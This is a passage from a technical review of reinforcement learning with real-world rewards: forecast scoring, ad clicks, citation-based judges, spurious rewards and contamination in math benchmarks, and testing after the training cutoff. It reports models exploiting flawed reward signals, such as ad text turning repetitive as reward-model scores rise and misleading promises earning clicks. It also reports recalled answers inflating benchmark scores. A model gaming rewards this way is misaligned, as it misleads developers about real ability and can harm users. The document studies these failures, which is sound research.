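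Each settled event can also provide more than one score. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 past events. The model forecast most events on several dates, which gave 3,965 tasks. For each task, it could search a news archive that stopped at the forecast date, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every possible outcome. All forecasts of an event were scored against its final outcome. This is valid because the Brier reward favours the best forecast for each date, which may be 40% in March and 80% in May, regardless of the forecasts on other dates. But forecasts of the same event all depend on one outcome, which is partly chance, so 3,965 scores carry less information than they would if each came from a separate event.

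Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so their Brier scores range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues. The table gives results on two sets of later events, Forecast-Dojo (230 events) and FutureX (343 events).

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: Brier | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | FutureX: Brier | FutureX: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
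| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the end and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

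A better score could come from finding better evidence or from drawing better conclusions. To separate the two, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Part of it didn't depend on evidence, since the trained model was also 0.035 better when it saw only the question.

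### Why forecasts drift towards 0 and 1

Turtel and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made their model overconfident. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one case, it gave a probability of 1 while also writing that it might be missing something. When they stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

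The division causes trouble because it discards the size of the errors, which is what makes the score reward honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 1.0. The table shows the advantage of the honest forecast, 0.7.

| Advantage of the 0.7 forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
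| Subtracting the mean only | −0.045 | +0.255 | +0.045 |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |

Without the division, the honest forecast scores slightly worse than the overconfident one when the event happens and much better when it doesn't. The division gives these small and large differences equal weight. The overconfident forecast is closer to the outcome seven times in ten, so the update shifts the model towards it.

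Ye and colleagues worked out the general effect. For large groups, training with the division acts as if the chance of outcome $k$ were not $q_k$ but

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\delta)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\delta)},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores if outcome $k$ occurs and $\delta$ is GRPO's tiny constant. In the example, the two standard deviations are 0.045 and 0.255, so the update pushes towards a probability of about 0.93 for an event whose true chance is 0.7. With other spreads, the formula can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. In the researchers' own runs it made them too extreme. The division worsened the probability scores but made no significant difference to how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the damage.

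Drift can still occur without the division. If the policy sees a settled question again, it can raise its reward by memorizing the answer, which is always 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained on each question only once, in date order. Lee and colleagues also suggest stopping training early.

Another remedy uses market prices, because the price for a single event is usually a better estimate of its true chance than an outcome of 0 or 1. Over many similar events, outcomes become the better guide, because luck averages out while traders' shared mistakes may not. A policy trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market. Lee and colleagues therefore favour using both. They describe an earlier method that combined them by accepting any forecast within 15 percentage points of the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast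 from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

Turtel and colleagues found a different fault after dropping the division. Some answers mixed Chinese and English or broke off in mid-sentence. For the longer runs, they added penalties for gibberish, stray languages and missing explanations. With these penalties, garbled text became less common and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. That share is higher than 7.9% but isn't necessarily worse, since some events are almost certain. Calibration error is a better test of overconfidence.

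### Advertisements and clicks

An advertisement can be scored by how many people click on it, even though, unlike a forecast, it contains no number to check against an outcome. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used click data to train a model that rewrites advertisers' text on Meta's platform. Showing every draft to thousands of users during training would have been slow, so they trained a reward model on old campaigns. Advertisers had often run several human-written versions of an advertisement with the same image and target audience. Jiang and colleagues turned these into about 7 million pairs, labelled the version with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner, and fitted the reward model as if the labels were human preferences.

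The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, only slightly better than chance. Random variation in clicks probably explains part of this, because it affects which version is labeled the winner. Each version had at least 2,000 views. At that minimum, a click rate of about 3% gives 60 clicks, give or take eight. A version whose true click rate is 5% higher would get three more clicks on average and come out ahead only about 61% of the time, so even a perfect judge of such pairs would often disagree with the label.

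Some of the reward model's errors were systematic, so they did not average out in training. Training pushed the language model towards longer text, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted a length penalty as well as the usual KL penalty. After enough steps, the reward model's scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose which version of the language model to keep.

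In a ten-week test in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States were randomly assigned to get suggestions from either the new model or one trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the other, a relative increase of 6.7% ($p=0.03$). The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 13% for that increase, so the test gives good evidence of a benefit but only an imprecise estimate of its size. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements.

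The second result makes the first harder to interpret. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them, and Meta's system then favoured the versions that performed best. More versions gave the system more to choose from, so part of the higher click rate may come from the larger choice and not from better writing. This makes the higher click rate weaker evidence that training on clicks improves the text itself, though the distinction hardly matters to an advertiser.

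The quality of the click data matters a great deal, as results from Alibaba's shopping platform show. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO to write product titles. A model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views. When they trained a model on 50,000 pairs without regard to reliability, its titles beat human-written ones in only 42.1% of live comparisons.

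Chen and colleagues then gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in clicks, and halved the weight of pairs whose result didn't repeat in a parallel test. They also began generating candidate titles by imitating a varied set of successful ones. The full method raised the live click rate by 1.11% over human-written titles and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%.

That revenue figure matters because a click doesn't always lead to a purchase. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these are too rare to give a usable signal. They acknowledge that training for clicks may conflict with creativity, and that their score doesn't measure whether the text keeps the advertiser's requested tone or whether users see varied advertisements. A misleading promise can also attract a click, and the score doesn't fall if the person is later disappointed.

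### Citations and research ideas

Citations take longer to arrive than clicks, but they come from readers who know the subject. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them as the score for judging and proposing research ideas. From papers published up to 2024, the researchers built 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had clearly more citations. They trained language models with GRPO to read both papers' titles and abstracts, reason about them and name the more cited paper, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice.

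The trained 30-billion-parameter judge chose correctly in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking (81.6%). A choice counted as correct only if it was right with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On papers from 2025, which are newer than those in the training pairs, training raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%.

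Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a second model, the policy. The policy read the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposed a follow-up idea. The judge compared every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter policy beat the same model before this training. Three large language models decided each winner by majority vote.

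| Judge used in training | Seed papers from the training period | Later seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| 4B judge, not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B judge, trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

An untrained judge already achieved most of the gain over 50%. Training it on citations added 8.5 points on one set and 12.5 on the other.

One objection is that citations reward fashionable topics and well-known authors as well as good ideas. For example, the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, but its explanation was partly that algorithms would stay relevant for longer, which concerns the papers' topics rather than their quality.

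Tong and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same researcher and came from the same quarter and subfield, and with 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved the judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so famous names and broad topics can't explain the whole gain. A fashionable method or a well-phrased title could still explain part of it. The judge also got better at predicting which of two conference papers had the higher review scores (from 76.8% to 88.5%), which suggests that it learned something about quality. But it may also have learned what is popular, because it got better at predicting online attention (from 78.1% to 86.3%).

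A judge that partly predicts popularity does little harm when it ranks finished papers, but training a policy on its choices rewards the policy for steering every idea towards popular subjects. Papers whose importance takes years to emerge count as losers in the training pairs, so the score may also discourage the unusual ideas that a good scientist would want. Nobody has carried out the proposed ideas, so they have no citations, and the win rates depend on three language models' predictions of which ideas will have an impact.

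## Why a rising score can reflect memory rather than learning

A model trained on text that reports an election's result can forecast that result perfectly without any skill at forecasting. The same can happen on any task whose material was public before the training cutoff. A model's test score may rise after training because the model learned a skill that also works on new problems. The score may also rise because the model adapted to the expected format, for example by putting its final answer where the grading program looks for it, or because it started using a familiar method more often. Or training may have made the model recall text from its earlier training data, such as a published solution to the test question. All of these can contribute to the same gain.

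A reward can strengthen recall without teaching the model anything. Suppose a policy attempts a mathematics question eight times. In two attempts it reproduces a solution from the web and gets the right answer, and in the other six it works the problem out and makes a mistake. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, GRPO gives each recalled solution an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update makes recall more likely, although the solution was already in the model's weights. Recall can also increase on test questions the policy never sees during GRPO training. If remembered solutions share a style, making that style more likely can bring out other remembered solutions.

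### Rewards with no information in them

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several scores that should have been useless. One gave each text 1 or 0 by coin toss. Another rewarded a wrong answer that the model often gave. A third, the format score, rewarded any text that put something in the box for the final answer, right or wrong. The table shows the gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition.

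| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Common wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised the MATH-500 score from 49.4% to about 71%. The coin toss can't have taught the model which answers were right, so training must have brought out something the model already had. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. Those rewards also mostly failed on models from two other families, Llama and OLMo.

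Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a habit of writing code rather than to recalled answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with scores assigned by coin toss raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%. The model also kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not have done if it had memorised only the answers.

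But the habit of writing Python doesn't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded common wrong answers only in responses without Python, the model improved as much on MATH-500 as it had before. The format reward, however, stopped helping under the same restriction. The habit could itself be a sign of memorised material, if the model had read solutions to these problems that contained code.

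### Finishing a question from its first half

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for recall by giving models the first 60% of a problem and letting them continue. A model that has never read the problem might guess its subject, but it will rarely produce the exact remaining words. The table shows how often two models reproduced them.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
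|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, a related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which was about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama wrote a different question about divisors.

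These completions are hard to attribute to a general ability to guess how mathematics problems end, because the completion rate falls to zero on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025. They are strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, but they don't establish that recall caused the gain from random rewards, because a model can have memorised a problem and still solve it by reasoning.

### How much of the gain was format

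Wu and colleagues also checked the model's score before any reinforcement learning. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, a set of markers that identify the text as a user's message. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on conversations in that template, and it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. That 21.6-point difference is almost exactly what Shao and colleagues gained from coin-toss rewards, and about three quarters of what they gained from rewarding correct answers. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore be the model adapting to the template.

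Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several claimed gains, including those of Shao and colleagues. If training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with a standard prompt containing a few worked examples.

But format and recall are hard to separate here. With the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 53.6% without it. The template presents the text as a message to answer. Without it, the model continues the text as it would continue a web page it had read. Learning to ignore the template may therefore let the model recall solutions it had memorized. Wu and colleagues interpret the gain as recall that became available once the model had adapted to the format.

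Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, measured how much format contributed to accuracy gains over the course of training. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for writing its answer in valid mathematical form. For the first 15 steps, its accuracy rose about as fast as with a reward for correct answers, and about 85% of the total gain came in those steps. After that, the format reward added little. Averaged over MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward and to 53.0% with the reward for correct answers.

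### Arithmetic that nobody had seen

To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300 others, using problems with five steps and with ten. The answers are often long decimals, so an all-or-nothing score would almost always be 0. They therefore gave partial credit according to the distance between the model's answer $a$ and the true value $b$:

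$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 100, an answer of 99.5 scores about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly destroyed the model's accuracy. If Qwen's strength in mathematics were enough to make random rewards work, they should have worked here too, so Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

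The experiment is good evidence that rewarding correct answers taught the model something beyond recall. It is weaker evidence about why random rewards raised scores on MATH-500, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new to the model. Long arithmetic has no wording to interpret and little choice of method, so there may have been no useful habit for a random reward to bring out.

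A later experiment supports this doubt. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems, with coin tosses as the reward. Coin tosses had almost no effect on versions saved early in the model's original training. Near the end of the main training phase, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, but coin tosses raised it by only 4.3. Shortly afterwards, after the developers began adding selected high-quality and task-focused data, coin tosses raised it by 26.8 points, from 13.5%. The problems were new, so the model couldn't have recalled their answers.

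The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later phase, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. A developer who ran the experiment once could have concluded that random rewards work or that they do harm.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the problems with strings of random tokens and trained one version of OLMo-2 on them, again with coin tosses as the reward. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction asked for reasoning and specified how to write the final answer, so it was probably enough to bring out a way of answering that the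 model already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already reach.

### Clipping, and gains on newer tests

Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping keeps the effects of random rewards from cancelling out on average, even though a coin toss favours no text over any other. Clipping blocks updates that would push a token's probability further past the 20% limit but allows those that push it back. A token with a probability of 0.50 can pass the limit in either direction, so it can be pushed back up or down. A token at 0.85 would need a probability of 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so it can only be pushed back up. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, such as Python code or a memorised solution.

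When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised scores, though scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they therefore attribute the gains to clipping and warn that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, although it does make the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards on the models Llama and QwQ, and argue that contamination of Qwen's mathematics models can't fully explain such gains. In their account, a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random training harms it less. Mao and colleagues found that this explanation is also incomplete. They trained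 two versions of OLMo-2 on the same texts with the same random rewards, and the later version gained more on average (13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of texts).

In a different reply to the contamination argument, Xin and colleagues report that their rewards for format and length also helped on three tests that Wu and colleagues had found almost free of memorised questions. The length score, which they added to their format reward, is highest when a solution uses about half the available space and lower when it is much shorter or longer. The combined reward still worked with clipping turned off, but that doesn't settle the dispute about coin tosses, because format and length provide some information about a solution's quality. The second row of the table comes from Wu and colleagues, and the others from Xin and colleagues.

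| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | MinervaMath | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with template | 3.3% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Untrained, without template | 16.7% | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Trained on correct answers | 16.7% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| Trained on format | 16.7% | 16.2% | 11.0% |
| Trained on format and length | 23.3% | 23.2% | 10.0% |

Compared with the first row, every kind of training appears to double or triple the average score. Compared with the second row, the format reward raises the average by less than two points, from 12.8% to 14.6%. The two groups' test conditions may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that most of the format reward's benefit on these tests came from offsetting the harm done by the template. The combined reward seems to have done more, since its average reached 18.8%. The better evidence for this is its nine-point lead on MinervaMath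 over the untrained model without a template, because its lead over that model on AIME 2025 is only two questions out of 30.

### Looking for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce recalled answers. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on misleading rewards and selected the MATH-500 questions it answered correctly only after this training. They then restored part of layers 18 to 20 to the weights it had before this training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the selected questions, but barely changed on LiveMathBench or on questions the model had answered correctly all along. Yan and colleagues conclude that these layers trigger retrieval of memorised solutions, which later layers turn into an answer.

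Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, gave a similar result. As training on wrong answers continued, the model's perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of question and answer. One would expect this if the model were learning to go straight to remembered answers while getting worse at language in general. In Llama, both kinds of perplexity rose.

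Yan and colleagues also built a detector that weakens the suspected circuit only when a question seems to trigger recall. It reacted to 79 of 128 selected MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It reacted to no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Developers could use such a test to find suspicious gains after training.

The weak point is how Yan and colleagues chose the questions. A model may go from a wrong answer to a right one because it recalled the answer, but also because it fixed its format or learned to reason better. When they retested the untrained model, it got 78% of the selected questions right, although they had selected them because it got them wrong. They also treat MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply, whereas Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised it. The contrast with the newer tests is still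 informative, since an edit that damaged reasoning in general should have lowered scores on those tests too.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, does not settle why random rewards raise scores, because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It does find agreement that almost any reward can look useful on a test published before the model. Recall probably explains a good part of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but the OLMo-2 results show that random rewards can sometimes help without recall.

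### New abilities, or old ones made more likely

Even when recall plays no part, training might only make a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. The usual test gives the model several attempts at each problem. Pass-at-k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

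Suppose an untrained model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 95% but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the chance of solving each problem at least once averages 99.7% for the untrained model but only 50% for the trained model, which never solves B. Training has made the model more reliable on A but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

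In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families, training algorithms and tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from did better with many attempts (large $k$). The starting models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

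Results from Xin and colleagues partly fit this. With 64 attempts, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500, and versions trained on correct answers, format, or format and length solved between 94.0% and 94.4%. These scores leave little room for improvement, so MATH-500 is a poor test for new abilities. On AIME 2024, the share of questions solved rose from 63.3% to 73.3% after training on correct answers, a difference of three questions.

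Other evidence suggests that training can give a model new abilities. On freshly generated arithmetic, Wu and colleagues' trained model beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one, though 16 is a small number for this test. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what it could do before. Such a sequence could help because a model that has mastered easier problems may sometimes solve a hard one, and can then learn from that success.

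Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle solve almost any problem. If its chance of solving a problem is one in a million per attempt, it needs about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of solving it, and most people would say it can't. Training that raised the chance per attempt to 50% would, in practice, create an ability. A large $k$ can also make the untrained model look more capable than it is, because lucky guesses sometimes solve problems whose answers are small whole numbers. Yue and colleagues' result is best read as describing the training runs they studied, since longer runs or better-chosen problems might achieve more.

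### When the memory is a plot or an abstract

In open-ended writing, a model can benefit from having read a text even if it doesn't remember it word for word. A model asked to plan the next chapter of a published novel may have read the book, or only a review or plot summary that reveals what happens. A model asked for a research plan may have read the abstract of the paper the task came from. In either case, it can write a detailed and apparently original plan by rewording what it remembers.

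Some scores reward recall more strongly than an answer key does. With an answer key in mathematics, a worked-out answer scores the same as a recalled one. Under Gurung and Lapata's next-chapter score, a plan recalled from the real chapter will usually score higher than an equally good plan for a different chapter. With the rubrics of Goel and colleagues, remembering the paper helps a policy meet the criteria it could not have inferred from the research goal. Judges who haven't read the novel or the paper can't tell a recalled idea from a new one.

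The completion test would miss most of this. A model might fail to reproduce a single sentence of a novel and still be able to identify the murderer. A more suitable test would be to give the model only the title and the characters' names and ask it what happens in the story. If it gave specific events that a reader couldn't guess from those details, it would be recalling them. A wrong answer would be less informative, because the full story might prompt a memory that the title and names do not.

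Fresh test material is also harder to get. A program can generate any number of new arithmetic problems with their answers, but it can't generate a new human-written novel, so developers have to wait for people to publish new documents.

The comparisons with useless rewards carry over more easily. A developer can train the same policy with rewards set by coin tosses, or by length and layout alone, and measure how much of the gain remains. This would take several runs because the results for OLMo-2 varied so much. The developer should also compare the trained policy with the untrained model under its best prompt, since a plan may score higher merely because it has the headings and level of detail that the judge rewards.

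Pass-at-k has no exact counterpart for chapter plans, because no program can check whether one of 64 plans is right. A reader or a model judge would have to pick the best, and might pick badly. For a novelist, the dispute about new abilities matters less than the problem of recall, because better recall of published plots doesn't help with a chapter nobody has written. A model that now writes on its first attempt a plan it used to manage once in a hundred is useful for an unfinished manuscript, even if it had the ability all along.

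## Testing on documents published after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a document that didn't exist when its developers collected its training data. Testing on later documents therefore removes the most direct way for memory to raise a score. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Find the latest date of anything the policy learned from, including the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
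2. Collect documents that first became public after that date.
3. Look for earlier versions, such as drafts, serial instalments, preprints and talks, and drop any document whose main content was already public.
4. Probe the policy for recall, for instance by giving it a title and asking what the document contains.
5. Keep all parts of a document together, either in training or in testing.
6. If the policy can search the web, switch the search off or limit it to pages saved before the document appeared.
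7. Repeat the first four steps for the evaluator, and ask human judges whether they know the document.

### Finding the real cutoff

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may still have been trained on later text. The date may cover only the main body of training text, and human ratings used in later fine-tuning may add a few newer facts. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This doesn't prove that its training data included the meeting,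 because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October and the date could have been a guess.

Researchers can also measure a cutoff. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) test a model on 200 multiple-choice questions for each month since January 2023, all about financial facts that became public that month. They fit a curve to the scores that falls from a high plateau to a low one, and take the first month on the low plateau as the model's cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a method from earlier work, which computes a model's perplexity on dated versions of the same documents and picks the month with the lowest value. Measured cutoffs can differ widely from official ones. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives a declared cutoff of July 2024 and a measured one of September 2023. When the model was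 asked for its cutoff, its answer was September 2021.

A measured cutoff is the date after which a model knows less, but the model may still have read many documents from the following months. A measurement can therefore show that a stated cutoff is too early, but it can't show that the model hasn't read a particular novel. The release date is safer because a model's weights can't reflect anything published after the developer fixed them. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

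Good records matter most for reinforcement learning, because contamination at that stage is hard to detect afterwards. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added half the questions from two mathematics competitions to a model's training. Standard detectors, which look for text that a model finds unusually probable, did little better than guessing at identifying the added questions. Tao and colleagues' own detector, which prompts the model to solve a problem in two different ways and checks whether the model's uncertainty follows the same pattern both times, did much better in their tests. But when Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried it on the open OLMo 2 models in *OLMo-Detect*, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, averaged 0.47. Guessing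 gives 0.50.

### Novels and preprints

Gurung and Lapata list release dates from January 2024 onwards for all 30 novels they used. The novels therefore came out after the December 2023 cutoff of Llama 3.3 70B, the model that summarised the stories. The policy and its frozen copy were Qwen 2.5 models released during 2024, so their training data could have included some of the novels. Gurung and Lapata report little evidence of contamination in these models, and because the books are recent, the policy is unlikely to have been trained on the full text of many of them.

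Reviews and plot summaries remain a risk. Gurung and Lapata chose popular, acclaimed books with chapter summaries on SuperSummary, a study-guide website, and people are most likely to describe the plots of such books online. They left out sequels, retellings of myths and stories about existing characters to keep each book self-contained, which also removed the novels that a model could partly know from older texts. The prompt limits what recall could add because it already contains a sketch of the whole story and a synopsis of the next chapter that averages 7.4% of the chapter's length, but recall could still supply details that the synopsis omits.

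Gurung and Lapata split their data by book, with 22 novels for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. Splitting by chapter would have leaked test material into training, since the prompt for chapter 13 includes the full text of chapter 12. Splitting by book also tests whether the training carries over to new characters and settings. But all 181 test chapters come from four novels, so one unusual book could shift the result.

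Goel and colleagues used three test sets, whose dates support different conclusions. The 685 machine learning goals come from papers at the 2024 NeurIPS and 2025 ICLR conferences, which also supplied training papers, so the policy may have read the test papers before reinforcement learning began. The medical papers date from March 2023 onwards. Goel and colleagues accept that the policy may have read some of these too, but argue that an improvement would still show that the training helped. That argument is weak if training can make the policy more likely to recall what it has read, as it seems to have done in mathematics.

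The third set avoids the problem because its 1,496 goals come from preprints posted in August and September 2025, after the release of the models in the study. The goals cover eight fields, from physics to economics. A policy trained only on medical papers scored 17.5% higher on them, in relative terms, than the model it started from. Neither memory of the preprints nor training in the same fields can easily explain that gain. Some preprints may have had earlier public versions, such as workshop papers, but these would have to be common to explain much of it.

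However, only a jury of three language models graded the plans for the new preprints, which were almost certainly not in the policy's training data. The human experts compared plans for the machine learning papers, which may have been in that data. A stronger test would have experts judge plans for new papers.

### Forecasts, and leaks through search

Forecasting allows the strictest design, in which the policy answers before the event. Han and colleagues trained and tested their models this way, so neither memory nor search results could have contained the outcomes. But a set of unsettled questions may provide less evidence than its size suggests, because many of the answers can depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that is asked many questions about American politics in 2025 before the 2024 presidential election. If it answers as if one candidate were certain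 to win, it has about an even chance of doing very well on most of the questions at once, with a score that a careful forecaster would rarely match.

Most experiments avoid waiting for outcomes by using a backtest, in which the model forecasts events that are already settled. Choosing events from after the training cutoff prevents the model from learning the outcomes in training, but the material it receives with the question may still reveal them.

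Search engines' date filters work poorly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the pages that two engines returned for settled forecasting questions.

| Search engine | Questions | Some page had important later information | Some page gave the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 393 | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 389 | 81% | 55% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 when the pages were free of leaks, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. The score fell to 0.10 when the pages leaked strongly. An experimenter who trusted the filter could have attributed the lower score to forecasting skill when it came from leaked answers.

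Websites often update a page without changing its date, or surround an old article with links to current news. Filtering out pages that mention later events would catch many of these cases, but search rankings can also reveal later information, because a search engine ranks old pages by what people find important now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Saved copies of the web from the right date exclude later edits and links, but preventing leaks through rankings also requires a ranking method that is simple or as old as the pages. Ye and colleagues' news archive, which stopped at each forecast date, similarly guards against later edits and links.

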